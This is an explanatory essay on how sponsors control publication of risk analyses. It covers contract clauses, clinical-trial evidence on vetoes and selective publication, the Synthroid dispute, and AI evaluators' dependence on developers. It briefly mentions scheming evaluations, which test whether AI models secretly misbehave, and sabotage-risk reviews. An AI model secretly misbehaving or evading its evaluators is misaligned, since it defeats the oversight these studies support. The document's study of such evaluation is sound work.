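# Publication rights for sponsored risk analysts, and how institutions disown their findings

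## Who sponsors risk analysis and who controls its publication

Risk analysis is the work of estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The organisation that creates a hazard usually knows the most about it, so it often pays for the analysis or decides who may see the evidence. A drug manufacturer pays for trials of its own drug. The operator of a nuclear plant holds the maintenance logs an engineer needs to judge whether a pump will fail. Such an organisation gains from an honest analysis, because repairing a fault costs less than an accident. But it may still want to keep a bad finding private, because it could lose sales, a licence or a court case if the finding became public.

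Disputes arise when an analyst wants to publish a finding that the organisation rejects. The contract determines part of the outcome. Much of the rest depends on informal pressure and on whether the law protects the analyst.

### The parties

The *sponsor* is the organisation that pays for a risk analysis or grants the access it needs. A company that lets researchers into its laboratory without paying them is still their sponsor, because it can withdraw that access. The *analyst* is the person or group that does the work. Many analysts have their own employer, such as a university, hospital or consultancy, called the *host institution*. The host institution often signs the contract with the sponsor, so an analyst may discover late that a grants office has already agreed to the publication terms. An analyst in a dispute cannot assume which side the host institution will take, because it has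 a reputation for honest research to protect but may also want the sponsor's next grant.

The people who rely on the report, including patients, passengers, regulators, insurers and firms that buy the product, did not sign the contract and have usually never seen it. They cannot tell a report that had no bad findings from one whose bad findings were removed. Large companies can be in this position too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that businesses that adopt other firms' AI tools rarely have the information from the developer that they would need to evaluate those tools in use.

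Sponsors can shape an analysis in other ways besides controlling its publication. Kalkar and colleagues write that the companies building the most advanced AI models largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. A sponsor can have legitimate reasons to want some of that control. An outsider working in its offices will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and a court may be able to demand documents once the company has shared them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) treats both as real drawbacks for AI developers, along with the risk that an assessor will find something improper.

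### Five positions an analyst can hold

How much a sponsor can do to an analyst depends on how the two are connected.

An analyst employed by the sponsor sees the most but usually has the least freedom to publish, because the employer sets the task, normally owns the work and can dismiss the analyst. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to interview the staff who run a safety system, partly because those staff often know things about it that nobody has written down. They also warn that employees may censor themselves when evaluators are present, or move a sensitive conversation to a channel the evaluators cannot see.

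A paid contractor can at least bargain over terms before starting. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, sets out its terms in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks for a fair market price and refuses any job where the pay depends on the result. Outside those contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules guard against payment for a favourable answer, but Charnock and colleagues caution that evaluators who depend on a developer for future work may still have an incentive to soften what they report.

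A grant-funded academic has money for a fixed period, often from a foundation or a government and sometimes from the sponsor itself. How much control the academic has depends on whether the funder can withdraw the money. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) classified twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa by who controlled the resources. They counted a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because nobody could withdraw it at will during the funded period. They counted free credits from a technology company, which let a researcher run tests on its machines or models, as only partly under the evaluator's control. When a grant ends, however, the academic needs another one. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common assessment fund, on the grounds that philanthropic support for such work is unpredictable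 and too small.

A regulator's appointee works under an order that the sponsor cannot cancel. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, can require an independent expert to review a firm. The firm pays for the review but has much less influence over it than a client has over a contractor's work. Kalkar and colleagues take this "skilled person" review as a model for settling disputes over AI findings. Some regulators use their own staff instead. Charnock and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant. An appointee answers to the regulator, so the regulator, rather than the analyst, may decide what the public sees. A law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 falls between appointment and ordinary contracting. From 2028, large AI developers must undergo an independent audit every year,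 but each developer hires its own auditor.

Some evaluators take no money from the sponsor but still cannot work without it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the clearest example. This nonprofit studies whether the developers of advanced AI systems could lose control of them. It is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from an AI company, and declines donations even from employees of the leading ones. But it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models and needs their permission to test unreleased ones. METR has disclosed that these benefits give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

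In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the use of AI agents inside four companies, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls. It had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its disclosure suggests that it was not trying to hide the influence. But readers have to rely on METR's own judgement of the claims it left out.

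### What an AI evaluator does

An AI evaluator is an analyst whose subject is an AI system or the company that builds it. Evaluators usually give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR. Some evaluations measure what a model can do in areas such as hacking or biology, where it might help a criminal. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. A third kind examines the company's safety procedures instead of the model. Developers run such tests themselves and bring in outsiders for a second view. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which describes practice among the forum's member developers, lists reasons for using outsiders: to confirm a company's safety claims, add an independent method and supply expertise that the company lacks.

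Almost anyone can test a model once it is on sale. Before release, when a bad finding could still delay the launch, only the developer can grant access. The developer also controls its internal records, so an evaluator it turns away has no other source for either. For its study of the four companies, METR received each model's raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working toward an answer) and non-public information about how the companies monitored their AI systems. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it used an unredacted version that the public did not have.

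Developers can put pressure on assessors without threatening them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that developers take part voluntarily and that assessors must stay on good terms with them to get access to the next model, so assessors may feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that would put that access at risk. The developer also decides how much time assessors get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, reported that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, while a voluntary standard in the field describes 20 or more as often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

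Evaluators accept a good deal of secrecy in exchange for access, and some of it clearly serves a purpose. METR (2026) limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Terms are harder to agree on for an *embedded evaluator*, an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to internal systems, records or staff. Embedded evaluators can find problems that no outside test would reveal, but they will also see far more that the company has good reason to protect. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. A month later, talks over who would control publication were still under way, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

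### Terms that govern a report, and ways to reject one

An analyst has a *publication right* if they may publish their findings without the sponsor's consent. Contracts limit this right in several ways that sound similar but have very different effects. Suppose a ferry operator commissions a university engineer to estimate the chance that one of its ships will capsize.

A *prior approval* term bars the analyst from publishing anything until the sponsor agrees. For example, a ferry operator can block an engineer's report by never signing it, without having to refuse or give a reason. Some of METR's earlier agreements with AI companies required it to submit certain reports for approval. Sponsors will tend to approve reports with good news, so the published evidence as a whole will look better than the full evidence.

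Under *review and comment*, the sponsor has a fixed period to read a draft and object to it, but cannot stop publication. The ferry operator has thirty days to read the draft and complains that the engineer has overestimated the waves, but the report is still published on the thirty-first day. Comments can improve a report. METR sent its draft to the four companies a week before publication, explicitly as notice rather than a request for permission, and made small corrections in response.

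A *redaction right* lets the sponsor remove specified kinds of information without blocking the rest. For example, the operator blacks out two pages on the locks of the ship's bow doors for security reasons, and the engineer publishes everything else. But if the wording lets the operator remove whatever it regards as confidential, it can remove the risk estimate itself, which gives it prior approval over the most important number in the report. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a narrow right for AI developers. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so a developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions.

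An institution can also distance itself from a report that it has no power to stop. A *disclaimer* is a standing notice that a report gives its authors' views and not the institution's. The engineer's university prints one inside the cover of every technical report. It rejects no particular finding, and the university wrote it before the engineer's analysis existed. A *disavowal* is a public or official act by which an institution rejects an analysis that it commissioned, hosted or published. For example, a week after the report appears, the ferry operator announces that it does not accept the engineer's estimate and considers the method unsound. Readers sometimes mistake a disclaimer for a disavowal, and an institution that wants to avoid arguing about the substance may be content not to correct them.

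### Publishing a finding, accepting it and getting it right

Arguments over unwelcome findings often confuse three separate questions. The first is whether the analyst may publish, which depends on contract and law. The second is whether the sponsor must accept the finding, which depends on what the sponsor has promised or what a regulator can make it do. The third is whether the finding is correct, which only evidence can help answer, and the best evidence may arrive years after the dispute.

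A sponsor can reject a finding without suppressing it. If a ferry operator disavows an engineer's published estimate, passengers can still read it and weigh the two accounts. Kalkar and colleagues build this into their design for AI. A company could answer the final findings by fixing the fault or by disputing it with reasons, and experts who took no part in the original evaluation would assess the dispute. Any unresolved issue would stay visible in the assessment record, so the company could reply to a finding but not veto it. Whether the company must act on the findings is a separate question. Charnock and colleagues ask developers to publish which recommendations they intend to adopt, which leaves room to decline some.

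Conversely, a sponsor can accept a finding completely, repair the fault and still keep the report secret, which people notice less. For example, a ship operator that repairs faulty doors makes its own passengers safer, but passengers on another company's sister ship remain at risk because nobody has told its owner about the fault.

Suppressed findings can still be wrong. Analysts make mistakes, and those who work on alarming subjects can be too ready to believe alarming results. A July 2025 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute criticised many tests for "scheming", in which researchers set up scenarios to see whether a model will secretly misbehave. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, and that people often exaggerated what the results meant. Researchers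 in the field replied that extreme scenarios show what a model is capable of, even if they do not prove that it will misbehave in ordinary use. Both positions have some merit. This exchange was possible because the studies were public. If a developer had vetoed them, outsiders could not have discovered the weak controls, and the researchers could have continued to believe that the company had suppressed a sound result.

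A sponsor who believes a finding is wrong therefore has good reason to answer it but little reason to block it. Answering it properly may take a second test, and the right to publish does little by itself to make one possible. Adan and colleagues treat freedom to communicate findings as only one condition of independent evaluation. An evaluator must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep assessing over time. The ferry engineer's critics can redo the calculation from the ship's dimensions. With an unreleased AI model, only the developer and the people it gives access to can repeat the experiment, so an evaluator may be free to publish a disputed result but unable to check it again.

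## What publication clauses allow, and how a veto distorts the record

A contract can give an analyst the right to publish in one clause and remove most of that right's value in another. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a sponsor's lawyers write confidentiality terms broadly to prevent leaks they cannot foresee, and terms that broad often cover the findings too.

### A contract read clause by clause

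Suppose the ferry operator and the engineer's university sign an agreement with the six terms below. The agreement is fictional, but real research agreements commonly cover each of these matters.

- Ownership: the operator owns all data and results from the project.
- Confidential information: this means any non-public information that the operator supplies or that arises from the project.
- Publication: the engineer may publish the results after sending the operator a draft, provided that the draft contains no confidential information.
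- Delay: the operator has 45 days to comment and may add 90 days to protect its commercial interests.
- Public statements: neither side may mention the agreement in public without the other's written consent.
- Survival: the terms on ownership, confidential information and public statements continue after the agreement ends.

Taken alone, the publication term looks like review and comment, since it gives the operator no stated power to refuse.

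Because the operator owns the data, the engineer cannot give the measurements to a critic who wants to repeat the calculation, and may have to return them before answering the criticism. The operator also owns the results, so the engineer can publish them only as the publication term permits. Under a more balanced contract, the operator would keep what it brought to the project, and the engineer would have a permanent right to use what the project produced.

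The definition of confidential information does the most damage. The engineer calculates the chance of capsizing from the ship's dimensions and loading records, which are confidential because the operator supplied them. The estimate is confidential too, because it "arises from the project". The engineer may therefore publish a paper only if it omits the estimate. Although the contract contains no prior approval term, the operator can veto publication of the estimate by declining to release it from confidentiality.

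This kind of veto is also harder to see than an open one. If an operator refuses permission to publish, people will probably ask why. Under the ferry contract, it can instead accuse the engineer of breaking a promise, and sponsors have brought legal claims against researchers over such terms. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), a study of drug and device trials, argues that a general reference to confidentiality without further explanation does not justify restricting or delaying publication.

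A narrower definition of confidential information can still protect the operator's legitimate secrets, such as the design of the locks on the bow doors. It would cover only items the operator marked as confidential when handing them over, and would leave out anything already public or that the engineer learned elsewhere. It would also exclude the findings by name. During the comment period, the operator would have to list the passages it objected to. The contract would specify that the publication term prevails if it conflicts with the confidentiality term.

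A delay gives the sponsor time to correct mistakes and to apply for a patent on any invention before publication discloses it. Kasenda and colleagues accept a delay for a pending patent, but not the permanent withholding of results. They also accept that a hospital taking part in a large trial may have to wait for the main results, since a separate paper on a few of the patients could confuse readers. The grounds for the ferry operator's extra 90 days are much broader, because almost any bad finding threatens its commercial interests. An engineer who sent a draft in late October could have to wait until mid-March, when most of the winter storms would be over. The contract should not let revised drafts restart the waiting period, which could otherwise go on indefinitely.

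Restrictions on public statements can be reasonable. A university may not want its name in a ferry advertisement, and the operator may not want the university to present a small contract as an endorsement. But the ferry contract forbids any mention of the agreement, so the public may never learn that an engineer examined the ship, and therefore not know to ask for the report.

Survival terms are easy to skip because they come near the end of a contract and look routine. The one in the ferry contract doesn't cover the right to publish. If the operator ends the agreement soon after reading an alarming draft, the engineer's duty of confidentiality continues, but the operator can argue that the right to publish has lapsed. An engineer should ask for the publication right to survive as well, and for most confidentiality duties to expire after a fixed number of years.

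### What clinical-trial agreements contain

Clinical trials offer unusually good evidence on how common such terms are. An ethics committee must approve a trial's protocol, the written plan for the study, before the trial begins. Committees keep these protocols, so researchers can later check which publication terms they contained and whether the journal article disclosed them.

Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials that two Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor either owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 contained other constraints on publication, and only four had none. The study appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2006 and again in Danish, as *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*.

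In 16 trials the sponsor could also see the data as they accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time and for any reason. A sponsor with either power can act before a manuscript exists, so it may not need to block one. None of the journal articles disclosed these arrangements. The researchers found similar constraints on publication in 44 protocols from 2004.

These figures describe powers that sponsors held, not how often they used them. *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post about the study, explains that the 1994–95 group contained only trials that had resulted in a publication. The group therefore excluded any trial whose sponsor had prevented its publication, so it could hardly have shown how often sponsors used their powers.

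A Danish drug industry body publicly attacked the integrity of the study's researchers and eventually formally accused them of scientific misconduct, the journalist Jonathan Gornall reported in the BMJ. Whatever the merits of that accusation, the finding does not depend on the Danish team alone, because Kasenda and colleagues later found widespread constraints in a much larger sample from other countries.

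Kasenda and colleagues obtained trial protocols that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. They did not ask the companies or investigators for permission, since those with the most to hide might have refused. Companies had sponsored or supported 647 of the trials, and 456 of those protocols mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of the 456 (86%), the company had the right to disapprove a publication or at least to review it. Only 39 (9%) left the investigators unconstrained, and the other 24 referred to a separate document that the researchers could not see.

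The 86% figure combines rights to disapprove with rights to review, so it is not the share of trials with a veto. The researchers had meant to count the two separately, but the wording was often too ambiguous. An unknown share of the 393 agreements may have given the company only a chance to comment. Investigators who cannot tell which right the sponsor holds may also give way to a veto that does not exist.

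Protocols left investigators unconstrained far more often when the investigators, rather than a company, formally sponsored the trial. Of the 417 protocols with a company sponsor, 14 (3%) left the investigators unconstrained. Of the 39 where the investigators were the sponsor and the company contributed only drugs, logistical help or part of the money, 25 (64%) did. Investigators with the most independent funding seem to have obtained the best terms, although the investigator-sponsored group is small.

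Of the trials with an agreement that Kasenda and colleagues could read, 268 led to a full article, and 197 of those articles (74%) did not mention the agreement. In 25 articles, the authors' statements suggested that the company had placed no limits on publication, but the trial protocols for 18 of those 25 contained limits.

A company can also influence an article without relying on any clause. Kasenda and colleagues found 388 articles for the full set of trials, and 260 of them had at least one company employee as a co-author. An employee who helps write the paper can argue over its conclusions from the first draft. That may improve the paper, since employees often know the drug well, but a reader who knows that the investigators had a formal right to publish still can't tell how much they conceded.

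American medical schools described their own standards in more encouraging terms. Michelle Mello and colleagues approached 122 schools in 2004 for a study in the New England Journal of Medicine, and 107 took part. According to Kasenda and colleagues, about 85% of those would not approve a contract that let a company revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish the results. In *Drug trial agreements called into question*, Croasdale (2005) reported that many schools still let sponsors influence publication in other ways.

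It can be true both that 85% of schools reject vetoes and that 86% of protocols gave companies a right to disapprove or review, because Kasenda's 86% includes review periods, which a school that refuses every veto can still accept. The figures also come from different places and kinds of evidence. The schools described what their contracts offices would accept in the United States, while the protocols showed what investigators and companies had put in writing in Europe and Canada a few years earlier. The survey of stated policy probably gives the more flattering picture, because a contracts office has reason to describe its standards at their best.

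Protocols do not settle an investigator's rights either. Kevin Schulman, a professor of medicine at Duke University, surveyed the contracts of 108 US medical schools. He told Relias Media, in *Industry-sponsored studies may need more protections*, that "research is governed by the contracts between the sponsors and institutions", not by the protocol the ethics board approves. A contract could therefore contain a veto that the protocol omits. Kasenda and colleagues could not see the contracts behind the protocols they studied, and recommend that future studies include them. Those protocols are also more than twenty years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what companies ask for now.

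### The journal editors' rule

Medical journals have some power over these terms because a favourable article in a respected journal helps a drug company sell its drug. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which sets standards that many journals follow, has used that power to discourage vetoes.

ICMJE's *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* (2007), a statement that first appeared in 2001, opposes contracts that require a sponsor's consent before investigators can submit a manuscript or that deny investigators the right to examine the data independently. It allows a sponsor to review a draft for a defined period, for example 30 to 60 days, so that the sponsor can apply for patents. The ICMJE editors would not publish studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Under these rules, the ferry contract's 45-day comment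 period would be acceptable, but its broad definition of confidential information would not.

The editors applied the rule beyond drug companies, warning that governments and other funders could also censor research, especially when its results contradicted current policy. In California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*, Mello argued that government sponsors, unlike industry ones, have no proprietary information at stake and would not take part in shaping manuscripts. Her point holds for ordinary research grants, but a ministry can have a policy to defend, and courts have had to limit what government funders may demand.

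Early evidence suggested that few contracts met the editors' standard. Schulman's survey covered agreements that medical schools had signed between November 2001 and January 2002, only months after the statement. Duke Health reported that, at the median school, 1% of agreements guaranteed a multicentre trial's authors independent access to all of its data. The figure was 50% where the school coordinated the whole trial. Most agreements gave investigators the data from their own hospital, which is not enough to check a result that depends on patients in dozens of others. Because contracts had had so little time to change, the survey is better evidence of the problem the editors faced than of whether their rule worked.

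Editors can't enforce the rule once a sponsor has used its veto, because no manuscript reaches them. The rule therefore has to work earlier, by making investigators fear that no good journal will take their paper if they accept a veto. The editors knew that investigators could have little bargaining power. They noted that private research firms had received 60% of drug companies' research grants in the United States in 2000, against 40% for academics. A university that rejected a sponsor's terms could lose the trial to a firm that accepted them.

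The same threat would mean little to a ferry operator, whose sales do not depend on journals. For sponsors like that, someone else, such as an insurer, a regulator or a large customer, would have to insist on the analysts' right to publish.

ICMJE has since expanded its guidance. By late 2024, ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* told authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to all of a study's data or with their ability to publish "when and where they choose". This advice covered non-profit sponsors as well as companies. Journals could also ask to see an agreement in confidence, which would let an editor catch the kind of contradiction that Kasenda and colleagues found in 18 articles. In January, ICMJE (2026) announced an update to its guidance on sponsor agreements. Under a new section in ICMJE's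 *Clinical Trials*, research agreements should expressly give authors access to the supporting data.

### Results filed with a regulator and results in journals

Protocols can show that a sponsor had the power to keep a result private. To find out which results went unpublished, researchers need a list of all the trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, keeps such a list. A company must register every trial it intends to use in support of an application, specify its methods in advance and submit the results, whether good or bad.

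Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's records to check the published evidence on 12 antidepressants. They identified 74 trials with 12,564 patients and searched medical databases for a journal article on each trial. If they found nothing, they contacted the manufacturer, finally by certified letter with a deadline for a reply.

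The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, meaning that the drug beat a placebo on the measure the company had chosen in advance. All but one of the 38 appeared in a journal. The other 36 were negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 appeared in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, presented the result as positive, and three were reported as unsuccessful. A doctor who read every article would have concluded that 94% of the trials were positive, but the FDA's figure was 51%.

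Missing trials account for only about half of that gap. If the 11 misleading articles had given the FDA's verdict, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have been positive. So the missing trials raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and the misleading articles raised it to 94%. All 11 highlighted a positive result as though it had been the main measure. Nine left out the disappointing main result, and two gave it less prominence. A contract that prevents a sponsor from blocking an article would not have corrected these articles. Readers also needed to know what the investigators had planned to measure.

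Selective publication made the drugs look more effective as well as more reliable. Turner and colleagues calculated an effect size for each drug, which is its average advantage over a placebo measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much patients' scores vary. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the benefit appeared about a third larger in the journals. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%. All 12 drugs still did better than a placebo when the researchers combined the trials in the FDA's data.

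The study does not show that sponsors vetoed the missing trials. Turner and colleagues could not say whether authors and companies had failed to submit them or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in combined articles. Other trials may have been too flawed for a journal to publish. The researchers replied that the companies had ample resources and had followed international guidelines, and that the companies owed the patients who took part a public reason for not publishing.

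Selective publication also happens without a sponsor or a veto. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal, one of Turner's co-authors, named the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes it as researchers' tendency to publish positive results much more readily than negative ones. Rosenthal imagined an extreme case in which journals contained only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the rest stayed in file drawers.

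The trials that Kasenda and colleagues followed also suggest that many trials go unpublished for reasons other than a veto. Full articles appeared for 60% of the trials that companies sponsored and 60% of those that academic investigators sponsored with some help from a company. Trials with no constraints on publication were published somewhat more often than constrained ones, at 72% against 61%, but only 39 trials had no constraints, so chance could explain the difference. The overall publication rate doesn't show how much harm vetoes do, however, because a sponsor can distort the evidence by blocking only a few unfavorable results.

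### How a veto changes what readers see

Suppose, for example, that engineers assess 100 ferries, each for a different operator, and reach an unfavourable conclusion about 30. Operators block 20 of those 30 reports. Ten favourable reports also go unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as an engineer changing jobs or nobody finding time to finish the text.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Total | Share unfavourable |
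|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 60 | 10 | 70 | 14% |
| Unpublished | 10 | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| All assessments | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30% |

Readers see 10 unfavourable reports among 70, or 14%, when the true rate is 30%. Two-thirds of the reports they cannot see are unfavourable.

The error depends on which reports are missing, not how many. If 30 reports had gone missing at random, about nine of them would have been unfavourable, and readers would have seen about 21 unfavourable reports among 70, which is the correct 30%. If the operators had blocked nothing and only the 10 favourable reports had gone missing, readers would have seen 30 unfavourable reports among 90 and thought ferries slightly more dangerous than they are.

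All 70 published reports in this example can be accurate, and a passenger who reads a favourable report about a particular ferry can rely on it as much as before. People go wrong when they generalise from the published reports. For example, an insurer might take 14% as the rate for ferries without a published report, and charge far too little to cover the 30 ships whose reports never appeared.

Vetoes can also hurt operators with safe ships. Once insurers learn that some operators can block reports, they may charge more for every ship without a report, including the 10 whose favourable reports an engineer hasn't finished.

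### When silence should count as bad news

Those 10 operators have a remedy, since they can finish and publish their reports. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out an argument in 1981 that starts from this option. If people know that a company has a report and could publish it, they should treat its silence as bad news. In the purest version of the argument, a veto would be useless, because keeping a report secret would reveal roughly what was in it.

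Suppose an inspector has given every ferry a safety score from 1 to 5, with equal numbers at each score. Operators may publish their scores or keep them private, but they cannot fake them, and publishing costs nothing. If nobody publishes, passengers will assume that every ferry has the average score of 3. Operators with a 4 or a 5 are better than that, so they publish. Passengers then realise that the remaining ferries score 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, which gives operators with a 3 a reason to publish. That leaves the 1s and 2s, whose average is 1.5, so the 2s publish too. Only operators with a 1 stay silent, and passengers can infer their score from that.

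The same can happen with the 100 assessments if readers have a list of the ships. A listed ship with no published report has a 67% chance of an unfavourable one, compared with 30% before anybody knew which reports had appeared. That chance rises as the 10 operators with unpublished favourable reports release them. Once all 10 have done so, every ship without a published report has an unfavourable one, and the operators that blocked publication have gained nothing.

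All of this depends on readers knowing that an assessment took place. Suppose the 100 ferries belong to a national fleet of 1,000, nobody outside the companies knows which ships the engineers assessed, and the other 900 are just as likely to have problems. Readers see 930 ships without a report. About 270 of the 900 unassessed ships would have received an unfavourable report if someone had examined them, and another 20 did receive one, which makes 290 of 930, or 31%. A missing report should therefore raise a reader's estimate from 30% to only 31%. Nearly all the ships without a report were never assessed, so an operator can block a bad report with almost no damage to its reputation.

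The ferry contract's ban on public statements may look less serious than a veto, but it protects the veto by hiding that there was anything to publish. The same problem arises with the unreleased AI models that METR's researchers refer to by codename, because the public can't conclude anything from a missing report on a model it has never heard of.

Medicine has responded by making the existence of a trial public before anyone knows its results. ICMJE recommends that journals consider a trial only if its investigators registered it publicly by the time the first patient agreed to take part. One stated purpose is to prevent selective publication. ICMJE does not regard registration at the end of a trial as a substitute, because a company could then register only the trials that had gone well. Registration does not force anyone to publish, and a sponsor can still keep the details of its product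 private, but people can see that a trial has produced no article and ask what happened to it.

Publication of antidepressant trials has improved since registration became common. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the earlier study with 30 trials of four newer drugs approved by the FDA between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals in a form that matched the FDA's verdict. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) did too, up from 11% for the older drugs by the researchers' later count. The journal articles overstated the average effect size by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

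Registration may account for some of the improvement, but journals began to require it in 2005 and a US law of 2007 required companies to report the results of many trials, so the study cannot separate their effects. It also covers only four drugs. Five negative trials of one of them, vilazodone, never appeared in a journal, and Turner, Cipriani and colleagues list no registration number for any of the five. Three trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, had no registration number either. Journals published one positive and one negative trial, but not the third, which was also negative.

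## Pressure through lawsuits, funding and jobs

A sponsor without a veto can still deter an analyst from publishing a finding by threatening a lawsuit, withdrawing funding or complaining to the analyst's employer. The sponsor does not need a strong legal case, because an analyst who would probably win in court still has to pay lawyers until the judgment, and may lose the next grant whatever the judge decides. The result often depends on whether the host institution pays for a defence and keeps the analyst in work.

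### Betty Dong and the makers of Synthroid

People with an underactive thyroid take levothyroxine to replace the hormone they lack. One brand, Synthroid, dominated an American market worth $600 million a year, helped by its manufacturer's claim that rival versions did not act the same way. In 1987 the manufacturer, Flint Laboratories, asked Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to test that claim. In *Thyroid Storm*, Rennie (1997) used letters and memos to reconstruct what happened next. Rennie worked at UCSF and was a deputy editor of JAMA, which eventually published Dong's paper, so he was not a neutral observer.

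Dong signed a contract in May 1988 under which her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. The university's rules forbade such prior approval terms and allowed a sponsor at most 30 days to comment, plus 60 more for a patent application. But the university did not require a central review of such contracts until 1993, and Dong assumed that the wording was routine. According to the law firm Alexander Law Group, a university lawyer read the contract several times after she had signed it and told her that the clause would not prevent publication and that the university would defend her.

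Dong, Hauck and colleagues (1997) gave 22 women Synthroid, a rival brand and two generic versions, each for six weeks and in random order. They measured how much hormone reached the blood, how high its level rose and how quickly it peaked. All four products met the FDA's general standard for treating drugs as interchangeable. Dong's group estimated that replacing Synthroid with the other products could save $356 million a year.

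Boots, which had taken over Flint, received the results at the end of 1990. Over the next four years it sent the university scores of complaints about the choice of patients, the blood tests and the statistics. The university investigated twice and found only minor problems. One department chairman called the company's conduct harassment.

The company's scientific objection was that Dong should have corrected for the hormone already in each patient's blood. When its researchers made that correction, the products no longer appeared equivalent. Dong's group considered the correction inappropriate, partly because it produced negative hormone levels. Rennie defended the study but accepted that a separate long-term measure had varied between individual patients despite similar averages, which might matter to someone switching products. Boots could have published these objections beside Dong's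 paper.

JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994 and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it on 13 January. A new university lawyer had concluded that the contract overrode her right to publish, and the university told the researchers that it would not defend them if Boots sued. One researcher said the company had twice raised the possibility of a lawsuit if Synthroid's sales suffered. The company denied making such threats.

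The university had more reason to fear a lawsuit than before because Boots was selling its drug business, and a paper that lowered the price could have led to an enormous claim for damages. BASF bought the business for $1.4 billion in March 1995 and merged it into a subsidiary called Knoll. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that publication could have harmed the sale.

Company employees then published Dong's data themselves in a 16-page article in July 1995. They gave her group no credit for the work, listed 18 "major study limitations" and reached the opposite conclusion. The lead author was an associate editor of the journal. Doctors could read the company's criticism almost two years before they could read Dong's study.

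The deadlock ended after the Wall Street Journal described the dispute in April 1996. That November, the FDA told Knoll that its promotion of Synthroid was misleading, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Later that month Knoll agreed not to block the paper, although it still rejected the conclusions. JAMA published the paper with its content unchanged on 16 April 1997, more than six years after Boots had received the results and two years and three months after it was originally due to appear. If Dong's estimate of the savings was right, that last delay cost patients and insurers up to $800 million. The true figure would be lower, because many doctors would have kept prescribing Synthroid anyway.

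Before anyone published, the university could have asked a judge whether the clause was enforceable. It raised the idea with the researchers, but they expected a long court battle and still feared that they would face any later lawsuit alone. Rennie doubted that Boots would have sued a university that stood by its staff, because of the bad publicity, though this was never tested. The university's refusal to defend the researchers was enough to stop the paper without a lawsuit.

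Knoll also had influence over researchers who had signed no contract with it. The American Thyroid Association received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from the company. Its members debated sending Knoll a letter asking it to allow publication, and narrowly voted against doing so. They had not been able to read the paper, and its senior author stayed away from the meeting, partly because the research contract forbade him to discuss the paper.

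### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Dong's contract at least contained a veto, but the Canadian company Apotex issued legal warnings over a finding from a trial whose contract had no confidentiality clause.

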